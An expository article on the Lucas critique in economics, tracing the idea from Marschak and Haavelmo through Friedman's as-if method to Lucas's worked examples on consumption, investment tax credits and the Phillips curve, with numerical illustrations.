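# The Lucas critique: when descriptions of behaviour fail after the environment changes

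## Structural models, fitted regularities and as-if descriptions

The Lucas critique is an argument about prediction in economics that the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. At the time, economists forecast the effects of new policies with equations fitted to past data on spending, prices and employment. Lucas objected that people's past behaviour depended partly on the policies then in force, so a new policy would change both their behaviour and the equations that described it. Other economists had seen the problem before him. Machine-learning researchers also run into it when a system trained in one setting has to work in another.

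For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the vault in Kentucky that holds much of the United States government's gold. Someone who had only the vault's accounts would find no robberies either in years when the government spent a lot on guards or in years when it spent less, and might advise the government to save the money. The forecast "no robberies next year" is very good as long as the guards stay, but it is useless for deciding whether to remove them, since thieves keep away largely because of the guards. To predict what would happen without guards, one has to start from what thieves would gain, what they know about the building and what would stop them.

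Guards on duty and thieves who know about them make up a *regime*, meaning a lasting policy rule or set of conditions under which people observe behaviour. Sending the guards home would be an *intervention*, an outside change to one part of a system that doesn't alter how the other parts work. Because the thieves would still want the same things and reason in the same way, they would respond to the guards' absence by acting differently.

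### A firm and a tax

Jacob Marschak set out the general problem in 1953, using the example of a monopolist, a firm with no competitors, that pays a tax. Marschak was an economist at the Cowles Commission, the research group that developed the first rigorous methods for estimating models of economic policy.

Let the firm sell q units a day at a price of 100 − q dollars each, so that it must lower its price to sell more. Each unit costs 20 dollars to make, and the government takes a tax of 10 dollars per unit. Daily profit is then

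(100 − q − 20 − 10) × q = 70q − q².

The manager knows none of this, but has tried four outputs and recorded the profits: 1,000 dollars at 20 units, 1,200 at 30, 1,200 at 40, and 1,000 at 50. The curve 70q − q² passes through all four points. It peaks at 35 units, with a profit of 1,225 dollars, and correctly predicts a profit of 1,125 dollars at 45 units, an output the firm has never tried. This curve is a *reduced form*: a fitted relation between observed variables that does not separate the aims, beliefs and constraints of the people who produced the data. Demand, cost and tax are combined in the single number 70, and the manager does not need to separate them as long as none of them changes.

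Now the government raises the tax to 30 dollars. True profit becomes 50q − q². A manager who trusts the old curve goes on making 35 units, expects 1,225 dollars and earns 525. Making 25 units would have earned the most, 625 dollars. The customers and the factory are the same as before, but the 70 in the old curve has become 50 because it included the old tax.

Something is *invariant* under a stated class of interventions if it stays the same when they are made. The demand curve and the unit cost are invariant under changes in the tax, but the fitted profit curve is not. A *structural model* has parts that are meant to be invariant under a stated class of interventions, so that it can predict their effects. Here it would list demand, cost and tax separately, and a forecaster would change only the tax.

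The manager needs only part of that model. If the manager knows that the tax is a fixed sum per unit and has risen by 20 dollars, they can subtract 20q from the old curve to get the new one, 50q − q², without knowing demand or cost. Only one combination of demand and cost matters, the 80 dollars by which the highest price any customer would pay (100) exceeds the cost of a unit (20). The treasury can use the same number. A profit-maximising firm that pays a tax of t dollars per unit makes (80 − t)/2 units, so the tax raises t(80 − t)/2 dollars a day, and revenue is highest, at 800 dollars, when the tax is 40 dollars. The treasury has to assume that the firm will look for its best output again after each tax change, and the old profit data do not guarantee that.

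Other questions require knowing demand and cost separately. Suppose the government replaces the unit tax with a tax of 20 per cent of the sale price. Our firm now earns 0.8 × (100 − q) × q − 20q, which is highest at 37.5 units. A second firm has customers who would pay up to 120 dollars, and its units cost 40 dollars to make. Under the old tax of 10 dollars, its profit was (120 − q − 40 − 10) × q, or 70q − q², the same as our firm's. Under the sales tax, its best output is 35 units and it earns 980 dollars, while our firm earns 1,125. A manager could not work out which of these two firms is theirs from data on output and profit under the old tax, however much they had. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, would say that demand and cost are not *identified*, meaning that the kind of data available does not determine them uniquely. Price records would distinguish the firms,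 since at 35 units our firm charges 65 dollars and the other charges 85.

The manager could also do without a theory of demand. If the unit tax had often changed in the past for reasons unconnected with the firm, the manager could have fitted profit as a function of output and the tax, and used the result to predict the effect of the next change. So a reduced form can forecast an intervention when the data already contain interventions of that kind. This fitted relationship would still not help with the sales tax.

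Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, draws from Marschak's paper the principle that economists should solve well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions, which he calls Marschak's Maxim. He argues that many policy questions need only "policy invariant combinations" of the underlying parameters. The 80 dollars is one such combination. Heckman adds that these combinations are often much easier to identify than the individual parameters.

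The maxim is attractive because economists had found by the 1980s that estimates from more ambitious, fully specified structural models were very sensitive to assumptions about the form of the equations and about unobserved factors. Heckman describes some published estimates of how taxes and wages affect labour supply as absurd. Many readers took a 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde to show that the standard methods, applied to non-experimental data, could not reproduce the result of a job-training experiment. Heckman disputes this. He and Joseph Hotz found in 1989 that the models that also fitted pre-programme data came close to the experimental result. He has a stake in that finding, though he cites later work on other experiments that agrees with it.

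Many economists responded by giving up explicit models and measuring "effects" from experiments, or from events that resemble experiments. This is a good way to learn what a policy did where someone tried it, but it does not by itself produce forecasts for untried policies, which are what structural models are for.

Many economists now call any model with explicit equations for households and firms "structural". Heckman notes that the term originally described a relationship that was invariant to a class of policy interventions. A model can easily be structural in the modern sense but not in the original sense, which is the one the Lucas critique concerns.

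### Autonomy, and what counts as structure

The idea predates Marschak. Haavelmo (1944) discussed it in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* as "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. In his example, someone driving a car on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed. Knowing this relation is enough to drive at a chosen speed, but establishing it is a poor way to learn how cars work, and it may break down as soon as any working part changes. The relation has little autonomy because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

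Haavelmo defined autonomy fairly precisely. A relation is more autonomous the larger the subset it holds in, out of all the structures an economy might conceivably have. A system of several basic equations can be solved so that each outcome depends only on variables given from outside. The solved equations describe the data just as well as the originals. But if one of the original equations changes, any or all of the solved ones may fail, while the remaining originals still hold. Haavelmo called relations derived by combining others "confluent". A confluent relation can never be more autonomous than the relations it was derived from, and it is usually less so.

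Haavelmo's main economic example, three decades before Lucas, concerns a policy rule and simplifies a theory of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. When banks lend more than people deposit, prices rise in proportion to the excess, and a higher interest rate reduces the excess by discouraging borrowing and encouraging saving. Suppose that for some years the banks also habitually raise the interest rate while lending exceeds deposits and lower it while lending falls short. Excess lending then pushes up both prices and the interest rate, so the two rise together in the data. In the model, cutting the interest rate would increase lending and make prices rise faster, but an observer of the data might conclude that a cut would stop prices rising. The observed relation depends on the banks' habit, which a new interest policy would end. Haavelmo concludes that the relation is of no use for judging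 a change in interest policy, however well it fits the data.

No statistical test on the old data can show whether a relation will hold after the environment changes. Haavelmo shows that two equations of identical form can differ completely in autonomy, depending on what produced them. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the phenomenon they describe, and he calls the construction of autonomous systems an art. He also distinguishes a relation's autonomy from its persistence, since a relation with little autonomy can last for decades if nothing disrupts it.

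Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's "potential influence", the difference it would make if it changed, from its "factual influence", the difference its actual changes made in a particular set of data. At Fort Knox, guards have a large potential influence on robbery but no factual influence in the vault's records, because nobody has ever cut their number far enough to tempt a thief. Anyone who keeps only the factors that matter in the records will therefore leave out the guards. Haavelmo thought this was a common cause of failure in economics. When the data look simpler than theory says they should, the researcher simplifies the theory to match and discards the parts that would have explained the next apparent break.

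If autonomy comes in degrees, one has to ask which changes a relation should survive. Leonid Hurwicz, another economist of the Cowles group, made this question part of the definition of structure in 1962. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, quote him: "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". Whether a relation is structural therefore depends on the system and on what the person asking for the prediction expects might change. Two people who have different changes in mind will probably disagree about which relations are structural, and on Hurwicz's account neither need be mistaken.

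The demand curve facing Marschak's firm, 100 − q, is structural for analysing a tax on the firm but not for analysing the arrival of a rival product, because customers with an alternative will pay less. Forecasting the effect of a rival would require a model of the customers' tastes and incomes, and these might also change under a different intervention, such as a long advertising campaign.

A *deep parameter* is a number that describes preferences or technology and that economists assume will not change when policy does. Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. Hurwicz's definition does not require parameters to be invariant under every possible policy, but the objection is serious if it applies to the particular policies that governments want to compare, and only evidence about those policies can settle it.

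### Friedman's as-if method

Economists in a different tradition question whether it matters what lies behind a relation that predicts well. The best-known text in this tradition is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, reprinted in Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007). Friedman holds that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. He argues that its assumptions need not be realistic, and that important hypotheses usually have quite unrealistic ones.

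Friedman starts with falling bodies. In a vacuum, a dropped object falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second on the earth. A compact ball dropped from a roof behaves *as if* it were falling in a vacuum, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. A feather does not, and neither does a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, which reaches its top speed well before it lands, even though the air is thinner at that height. So one cannot decide whether the formula applies by checking whether the air pressure is close enough to zero.

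Friedman proposes that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours are, and as if it knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they will usually be denser on the south side, and less so or not at all where something shades that side. One could replace it with a long list of rules, one for a tree in an open field, another for a tree on the northern slope of a wooded hill, and so on. The single hypothesis summarises the whole list and also covers cases that are not on it.

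Friedman argues that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them instantly, and that firms behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and maximised expected returns. He is confident in the claim about firms partly because a firm that strays far from profit-maximising behaviour, whatever its reasons, tends to lose resources and disappear. He puts more weight on the hypothesis having survived many applications.

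Each of these is an *as-if description*, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had certain goals and beliefs, without claiming that it has them. Such a description has an advantage over a plain fitted rule when conditions change. If a tower block rises to the south of the tree, someone who has recorded only that leaves are denser on the south side has no basis for predicting what the leaves will do, while the sunlight hypothesis still gives a definite prediction.

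Summaries of Friedman's essay often omit his requirement that people who use a formula specify the circumstances in which it works and how large its errors are elsewhere. He writes that this specification "is itself an essential part of the hypothesis". By that standard his own leaf example is incomplete, because he admits that he does not know in which circumstances it holds. He guesses that the kind of tree and the soil would matter.

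The gap matters when a tower block changes the light a tree gets. Friedman mentions the ordinary explanation for the pattern, that leaves grow and survive better where there is more sun. On that account, the tree adjusts over months or years, as old leaves die and new ones grow. If leaves could move at once, it would adjust in an afternoon. The two accounts give the same prediction for a tree that has always stood in the same light, but different predictions for the weeks after the tower block is built. Friedman prefers the growth account because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests.

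In his 1992 essay *Why Look Under the Hood?*, Hausman sets out the argument that he thinks has persuaded economists, whether or not Friedman quite meant it. A good hypothesis predicts well for the phenomena it is meant to explain, so the only test of a hypothesis is whether it predicts them well, and nothing else about it, including the realism of its assumptions, matters to its worth. Hausman replies that nobody buys a used car on that basis. By the same reasoning, a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test of a used car would be whether it does, and nothing a mechanic finds under the hood would be relevant.

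The mistake is in the middle step. A road test would be conclusive if it covered everything the car will ever do, but it covers only a small part of that. A mechanic's inspection adds information about the rest, and Hausman says that it matters most when the car has broken down or when the buyer wants to use it in new circumstances, as happens when a policy changes. He grants that some faults make no difference (a broken air-conditioner in Alaska) and that a long record of good service makes inspection less important. He would presumably let a forecaster use a well-tried curve to predict next year's profits if the tax stays the same.

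This shows only that the past success of as-if descriptions is incomplete evidence that they will hold when conditions change. In a short comment in the same anthology, Herbert Simon argues that if real conditions come close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately right. This principle, which Friedman's account lacks, makes the assumptions useful for judging where the theory will hold. Someone who knows that the falling-body formula ignores air resistance, and that resistance matters more for light objects and at high speeds, can expect the formula to be inaccurate for a feather. On Friedman's account, they would have to test the formula on a feather to find out.

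### Rule, goals and mechanism

Distinguishing three levels of description makes the disagreement easier to follow. In Haavelmo's simple scheme of how a person or firm decides, given conditions and a system of preferences together lead to a best decision. He observed that if each set of conditions has exactly one best decision, one may "jump over" the middle link, the preferences, and say that the conditions determine the decision. This gives a *decision rule*, a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. Restoring the preferences and adding the agent's beliefs about its situation gives a description in terms of goals and beliefs, which may be only an as-if description. Below both is the internal mechanism, the process in a head, an office or a computer that produces the decision.

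Marschak's firm can be described by its decision rule, its goals and beliefs, or its mechanism. Suppose the highest price any customer would pay, a, varies from day to day and the manager can observe it. Under the 10-dollar tax, the firm's decision rule is to charge (a + 30)/2 dollars. Its goal is to maximise profit, and it knows that a unit costs 20 dollars to make and 10 in tax. Two managers could follow the same rule through different mechanisms. Ana looks up the tax every morning, adds it to the production cost and works out the best price. Ben learned years ago to charge halfway between 30 dollars and the most anyone would pay, and has forgotten where the 30 came from.

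While the tax stays at 10 dollars, nobody can tell Ana and Ben apart by their prices, and the same decision rule and as-if description fit both. After the tax rises to 30 dollars, on a day when a is 100, Ana charges 75 dollars, sells 25 units and earns 625 dollars, while Ben charges 65 dollars, sells 35 units and earns 525 dollars. The decision rule now fits only Ben, and the as-if description fits only Ana, who still behaves like a well-informed profit-maximiser. Lucas's own argument assumes that people are like Ana and change their rules while keeping the same goals.

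Friedman would probably reply that firms like Ben's lose money and eventually change or close, so the profit-maximising description becomes accurate in the end. That may be true, but it is little help to a treasury that needs a revenue forecast for the coming year, and a monopolist can survive its mistakes for longer than a firm with competitors. One could also defend the description by saying that Ben still maximises profit but believes the tax is 10 dollars. That fits his behaviour perfectly, but the old data gave no reason to expect that Ben would keep an outdated belief while Ana updated hers.

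A description is structural, in Hurwicz's sense, if it stays fixed under the changes in question, whether or not it describes the underlying mechanism. Ana's profit goal may not be written down anywhere, and someone who studied her working day closely might find only a calculator and some habits. If her choices still fit that goal through every change of tax, the as-if description is structural for taxes. The same holds for a utility function, which represents an agent's preferences as a number that the agent acts to maximise. It can be invariant without corresponding to anything in the brain.

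Being internal does not make a description invariant either. The 30 dollars is in Ben's head, but it will change once his accountant talks to him. Inspecting the two offices before the tax change would still have been useful, because it would have shown who looks up the tax and therefore whose prices would change.

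## Consumption and the investment tax credit: Lucas's argument with numbers

In the early 1970s economists used large systems of fitted equations both to forecast the next few quarters and to compare policies over many years. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote their method in one line:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, for example its consumption, investment and prices. The variables in x(t) come from outside the model and include those the government sets, such as tax rates. The term ε(t) is a random shock. The economist chooses the form of F in advance and uses past data to estimate θ, the list of numbers in the equations, which might include the amount households spend out of an extra dollar of income. To evaluate a policy, the economist keeps θ fixed, feeds in the values of x that the policy would produce, and runs the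 equations forward.

Most of the equations in F are decision rules of households and firms. Lucas argued that econometric models consist of people's optimal decision rules, and that these rules vary systematically with the behaviour of the variables that matter to the people deciding. Therefore any change in policy will systematically alter the models. Better estimation would not help, because the true θ itself changes with the policy. An economist who knew its old value exactly would still get the simulation wrong.

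Lucas proposed two equations instead:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)) and y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

The first is the government's policy rule, with parameters λ and occasional departures η. The second is the old model, except that θ is now a function of λ. A policy is a choice of λ. Changing λ affects the economy through both x and θ, so the economist has to find out how θ depends on λ. In Marschak's example of the taxed firm, θ was the fitted 70, λ was the tax, and θ(λ) was 80 − λ. Lucas's cases are harder because they involve people's forecasts.

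Lucas wrote that Friedman, John Muth and, much earlier, Frank Knight had already made most of his argument, and that the founders of econometrics, including Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated most of his criticisms. He took the name for the framework he was attacking, "the theory of economic policy", from Tinbergen.

### Why a good forecasting record was not evidence

The models forecast well, and Lucas praised them for it. If θ were fixed, their accuracy would also be a reason to trust their policy simulations. Small errors in forecasting the next quarter would mean that the shocks were small, so long simulations would be accurate too.

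But in practice forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data always improve the estimates when θ is fixed. They often refitted their equations. When an equation had predicted too much for several quarters in a row, they lowered its intercept by the average error before the next forecast.

These habits make sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which θ takes a random step every period, and showed that forecasting methods based on it did well over short horizons. Suppose a coefficient moves by about 0.01 in a typical quarter. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating it will never be far off. But after 100 quarters the coefficient will typically be about 0.1 from where it started, and this distance keeps growing without limit. So a forecaster can predict the next quarter accurately while knowing almost nothing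 about the distant future under any policy.

Lucas suspected that some of the drift came from people adjusting their decision rules as their environment changed. If so, a new policy would shift θ in a particular direction, which a model of random drift cannot predict.

### A permanent rise in income

His first example is household spending. In Friedman's theory of 1957, people spend a roughly constant fraction k of their *permanent income*, which is the steady yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the income they actually expect. If a dollar next year is worth β dollars today, then

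permanent income = (1 − β) × [y(t) + β × E y(t+1) + β² × E y(t+2) + …],

where y is now the person's income and E stands for their forecast.

The theory has little content until someone specifies how people forecast. Lucas used *rational expectations*, the assumption that agents' forecasts match the true probabilities of the system they live in. Muth, who gave the assumption its name, had worked out a useful case. Suppose some changes in a person's income last and others are gone the next year, and the person cannot tell which is which. Then the best forecast for every future year is the same weighted average of past incomes,

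(1 − m) × [y(t) + m × y(t−1) + m² × y(t−2) + …].

The number m says how fast the weights fall as one goes back in time. It is low if most changes in income last, because then the latest figure is a good guide, and high if most of them are temporary. Putting this forecast into Friedman's theory gives an equation that an economist can fit:

spending = k × {(1 − β) × y(t) + β(1 − m) × [y(t) + m × y(t−1) + m² × y(t−2) + …]}.

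An economist could also find this equation by trial and error, and it would fit just as well. The equation is a reduced form because k and β describe the consumer, while m depends on how the consumer's income has behaved.

Now suppose the government promises the consumer an extra 1,000 dollars a year for ever, and the consumer believes it. Let β be 0.95, m be 0.7 and k be 0.9. Permanent income rises by 1,000 dollars, so spending rises by 900 dollars at once. The fitted equation treats the new money like any other rise in income, which might not last. Its first-year forecast is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335 of the true effect, or about 300 dollars. The forecast is about 480 dollars in the second year, 610 in the third and 875 in the tenth. *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy* (Taylor, 2013) uses the same case, with a permanent tax cut as the policy, to show how far the model understates the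 initial response.

The error in this example fades, but it would persist if the payment grew by 2 per cent a year. The consumer, who knows the growth rate, bases spending on an average of present and future payments, weighted towards the near future. This average is 1.61 times the current payment. The fitted equation averages the current payment with past ones, which are smaller, and in the long run it gives 0.96 times the current payment. So the forecast settles at 59 per cent of the true response.

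The error can also be permanent when a policy leaves average income unchanged. Suppose the government adds a random amount to income each year, with an average of zero, and that this doubles the variance of temporary income changes. Consumers who know about the policy will give less weight to the latest year's income. By Muth's formula, m rises from 0.7 to 0.78, and the immediate response to an extra dollar of income falls from about 30 cents to 24. The old equation still predicts average spending correctly, but it keeps mispredicting how much spending fluctuates.

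In these examples the old equation overpredicts how much spending responds to income when income fluctuates more, and underpredicts it when income becomes more dependable. Whelan (2021), in *Rational Expectations and Consumption*, gives a more extreme case of overprediction. Households expect labour income to grow by 2 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 6 per cent. In the data, each extra dollar of income goes with 1.50 dollars of extra spending, because higher income this year has always meant higher income in later years. If the government then announces a one-year tax cut, each dollar of the cut raises spending by less than 6 cents.

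Some economists hoped θ would change slowly enough for the old equations to be good enough for a few quarters. Lucas answered with a similar example, an openly temporary income-tax surcharge. It reduces people's income now but hardly changes their permanent income, so the share of after-tax income they spend should jump immediately.

The theory can be tested on the one-off rebates that the United States government sent people in 2008 to stimulate spending. Taylor regressed national consumption from January 2000 to October 2008 on its previous value, the rebates and other disposable income. An extra dollar of other income was associated with an immediate 21-cent rise in spending. For a dollar of rebate the rise was 5 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The theory predicts this difference, but one round of rebates during a recession is weak evidence.

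Other evidence is less favourable. Whelan reports that consumption follows current income more closely than it would if households planned ahead in this way. Some people cannot borrow against future income, and others may not plan like this at all. John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw estimated in 1990 that about half of households spend their current income.

That would shrink the error in Whelan's example without removing it. If half of all income goes to households that spend whatever they receive, the old data would show about 1.25 dollars of spending for each dollar of income, while a one-year tax cut would raise spending by about 53 cents per dollar. Those households' decision rule does not change with the policy, so the old equation would have been fine for them.

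### A tax credit that comes and goes

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The United States introduced one in 1962. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published estimates of how much such measures raised investment, and Lucas chose to examine their work because he thought it was among the best of its kind. They combined the relevant taxes into a single figure, the cost of using a piece of capital for a year, and treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas pointed out that a credit meant to fight a recession is supposed to be temporary, so that firms bring forward purchases they would have made later.

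Suppose a machine costs 100 dollars. In the figures Lucas took from Hall and Jorgenson, the firm needs a return of 14 per cent a year on its money, and the machine loses 15 per cent of its value in a year. Without a credit, the firm pays 100 dollars now, equivalent to 114 dollars in a year's time, and then has a machine worth 85 dollars, so using it for the year costs 29 dollars. With a 10 per cent credit, the machine costs 90 dollars. A credit next year would also reduce the used machine's value, because a buyer could get a new one at a discount.

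| Credit this year | Credit next year | Cost of using the machine for a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 114.00 − 85.00 = 29.00 dollars |
| 10% | 10% | 102.60 − 76.50 = 26.10 dollars |
| 10% | none | 102.60 − 85.00 = 17.60 dollars |
| none | 10% | 114.00 − 76.50 = 37.50 dollars |

Lucas assumed that the demand curve for the firms' product is a straight line, so every dollar off this yearly cost raises the capital that firms want by the same amount. He also assumed that firms reach that level within a year. The tax on profits changes all the effects of the credit in the same proportion, so one can leave it out when comparing them.

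In Hall and Jorgenson's method, introducing the credit moves the firm from the first row to the second and saves it 2.90 dollars. Now suppose that firms are nearly sure the credit will be on next year if it is off now, and off next year if it is on now. Switching it on then moves the firm from the fourth row to the third and saves it 19.90 dollars, so the effect on desired capital is almost seven times as large.

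Lucas's formula covers the cases in between. Let q be the probability that a credit which is off this year will be on next year, and p the probability that one which is on will stay on. With a required return r and depreciation δ, switching the credit on reduces the yearly cost by

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] × the credit.

If the credit always lasts one year and is off for five years on average, p is zero and q is 0.2. The saving is then 13.10 dollars, about 4.5 times the figure from the permanent-credit method.

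These ratios measure the effect of switching the credit on when firms already expect it to come and go, not the effect of setting up such a regime. Under the five-year pattern, the machine costs 30.70 dollars to use in an off year, more than the 29 dollars it would cost if no credit had ever existed, because the firm might lose money on it when the credit returns. Firms therefore invest less in those years. Averaged over a long period, the policy lowers the cost by 48 cents a year, exactly a sixth of what a permanent credit would do, since the credit is on for a sixth of the time. Its only other effect is to move investment from one year to another.

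The ratios also depend on the assumption that firms adjust within a year, and they become smaller the longer firms take. Lucas expected a more realistic account of delays to lower the 4.5 somewhat, but he still thought the credit's potential stimulus might be several times Hall and Jorgenson's estimate.

### What people know about the rule

All of this requires firms to know p and q. Lucas acknowledged this and did not claim to have a better estimate of the 1962 credit's effect. Getting one would mean working out what rule firms thought the government was following, which might be impossible because the credit was new.

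Lucas also could not forecast the effect of a policy that takes people by surprise. The economist Franklin Fisher had remarked that even if one can't fool all of the people all of the time, one may be able to fool them some of the time. Lucas agreed, but replied that if nobody knows how people will interpret a policy, there is no reason to expect the old equation to forecast its effect correctly either. When a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people may notice only that things have become more erratic, and θ will move in ways nobody can predict.

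Lucas concluded that economists can make scientific comparisons only between rules that people understand, and that governments wanting to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". His argument was about what economists can predict, and he allowed that officials using their own judgement might do better than any rule, though he thought nobody could show it from data.

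Sweden had something close to the kind of rule Lucas had in mind. From 1955, Swedish firms could put up to 40 per cent of their pre-tax profits into an investment fund and deposit part of the money, interest-free, at the central bank. In recessions the government let them withdraw it to pay for new investment, which reduced the effective price of a building by nearly 30 per cent. The government did this in 1958, 1962 and 1967, as it had announced it would. Taylor (1982), in *The Swedish Investment Funds System as a Stabilization Policy Rule*, used the scheme as a rare chance to study a policy rule that firms knew.

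In the simplest version of his model, a firm's investment rises by A kronor when demand for its product rises by one krona, and

A = v × a − g × s.

Here v is the amount of capital the firm wants per krona of output, and a is the fraction of a change in demand that it expects to last into the next year. The policy parameter g measures how much the scheme lowers the cost of investment in bad times relative to good ones. The number s is positive and depends on a, interest, depreciation and the cost of having the wrong amount of capital. So A is an example of Lucas's θ(λ), where λ is g, and a stronger scheme should make A smaller.

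The data fit this pattern. Investment in factory buildings hardly responded to changes in output in Sweden while the scheme was working as a stabiliser. It responded clearly in the United States, and in Sweden later, when the subsidy had become more or less permanent. Taylor calculated that with g at zero, the total response would have been about 0.034 kronor per krona of extra GDP, at most half the response in the American or later Swedish data. The scheme therefore explains only part of the difference. Part of the rest seems to be due to demand swings fading faster in the earlier period, when a was 0.44, compared with 0.77 for 1966–78.

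The estimates are shaky because Taylor chose three of the model's parameters so that the response under the scheme would be exactly zero, and the fitted coefficients were imprecise. Martin Baily, who commented on the paper, also pointed out that in a small country that trades a lot, factory building may not follow recent GDP very closely under any tax system.

Taylor also found that such a scheme can backfire if firms can foresee the exact dates of the releases. They would then put off building just as a recession was starting, because it is expensive to buy a machine the year before a discount, as the table's last row shows. The American economist Arthur Okun had raised the same worry about tax credits in 1972. For the scheme to steady investment, firms have to know the rule without being able to predict exactly when the government will apply it.

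Between 2002 and 2004, American firms could immediately deduct 30 per cent, and later 50 per cent, of the price of certain equipment and structures from taxable profit, with the usual depreciation on the rest. House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, estimated that this was worth at most 5 per cent of the purchase price. Even so, investment rose sharply in the long-lived goods that gained most from it. Lucas's formula would suggest this, since timing matters most for long-lived goods. With interest and depreciation both at 2 per cent a year, a credit that firms know will end after a year cuts the yearly cost about 25 times as much as a permanent one.

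The law was due to expire at the end of 2004, but in a survey that January 62 per cent of business economists expected Congress to extend it. House and Shapiro argue that any real chance of expiry still gave firms a strong reason to buy early. The size of the effect would depend on that chance. With the equipment figures used above and no credit expected beforehand, a firm that was certain the credit would end after a year would respond 3.9 times as strongly as it would to a permanent credit. A firm that thought the credit had a 62 per cent chance of continuing would respond only 2.1 times as strongly. A forecaster who took p from the expiry date in the law would therefore have overestimated the response of firms that thought an extension was likely.

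## The Phillips curve and the change of monetary policy in 1979

Lucas's third example was the Phillips curve, which seemed to show that governments could keep unemployment permanently low if they accepted some inflation. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British wage growth with unemployment from 1861 to 1957, and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States in 1960, using price inflation instead of wage growth. Economists now use the name for almost any relation between inflation and either unemployment or output.

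The large econometric models contained such a relation too. Lucas traced it to a 1955 model by Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger, and observed that every later generation of forecasting models had kept it. Simulating a model under a range of policies gave a "long-run" curve of average inflation and unemployment, and a government could choose a point on it as if from a menu. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) quotes a 1979 paper in which Lucas and Thomas Sargent recalled that, on the menu of the late 1960s, the United States could hold unemployment at 4 per cent if it accepted inflation of 4 per cent a year.

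Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued at the time that no such choice existed. Once inflation has been 4 per cent for a while, workers and firms expect it and build it into their wages and prices. Unemployment then returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, which does not depend on inflation. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, presents the critique as a generalisation of this argument.

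Economists tested Friedman and Phelps's claim by simulating it in large econometric models, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas thought these tests were irrelevant. To show why, he built a small model economy in which the claim was true by construction, and asked what an econometrician would find there.

### Sellers who see only their own price

The economy has many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in their own market straight away, but not the general level of prices. Baking more bread is worthwhile for a baker if the price of bread goes up because people want more of it, but not if all prices are rising, since flour, rent and everything else the baker buys will cost more as well.

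Suppose the baker expected all prices to rise by 2 per cent, and the price of bread rises by 5. The baker has to guess how much of the extra 3 points is special to bread. The best guess depends on how much two things usually vary: the gap between a single market's price and the general level (the relative price variance), and the gap between the general level and what people expected it to be (the general price variance). Lucas assumed that both follow the normal bell-shaped distribution. The share of a price surprise that the baker should treat as special to bread is then

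w = relative price variance / (relative price variance + general price variance).

If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5, and the baker attributes 1.5 points to demand for bread and 1.5 points to inflation. Let the *supply response* be 2, so a seller produces 2 per cent more for each 1 per cent rise in their perceived relative price. The baker therefore bakes 3 per cent more.

Across many markets the special movements cancel out, and only the general surprise is left. For the whole economy,

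output above trend = w × supply response × (inflation − expected inflation).

With the numbers above, the slope is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a point of surprise inflation raises output by 1 per cent. If monetary policy becomes erratic and the typical surprise in the general price level doubles, the general variance quadruples, w falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the slope falls to 0.4. Sellers' tastes and ovens have not changed, but they have learned that a price rise is probably just inflation.

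In a calm period, when inflation varies at random around 2 per cent and people always expect 2, the data follow the line "output above trend = inflation − 2". Adding past inflation to the equation does not improve the fit, so an econometrician would notice nothing wrong. The line implies that a government could keep output 4 per cent above trend for ever by keeping inflation at 6 per cent. But people would then come to expect 6, and output would return to trend.

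| Regime | Output above trend | At 2% inflation | At 6% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation averages 2%, small surprises | inflation − 2 | 0 | +4% |
| Inflation averages 6%, small surprises | inflation − 6 | −4% | 0 |
| Inflation averages 6%, surprises twice as large | 0.4 × (inflation − 6) | −1.6% | 0 |

Moving from the first regime to the second changes the constant in the Phillips curve but not its slope. Average output is no higher, and returning to 2 per cent inflation before people expect it would now cause a recession.

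Lucas could also explain why the simulations kept finding a permanent trade-off. Suppose that 60 per cent of any rise in inflation carries over into the next year. Sellers know this, and output rises by 1 per cent for each point of inflation they did not foresee. The fitted equation will then show output rising by 1 per cent for each point of this year's inflation and falling by 0.6 per cent for each point of last year's. Economists usually added the two coefficients and concluded that a permanent extra point of inflation raises output by 0.4 per cent. The true effect is zero, and the 0.4 only reflects how quickly rises in inflation used to fade.

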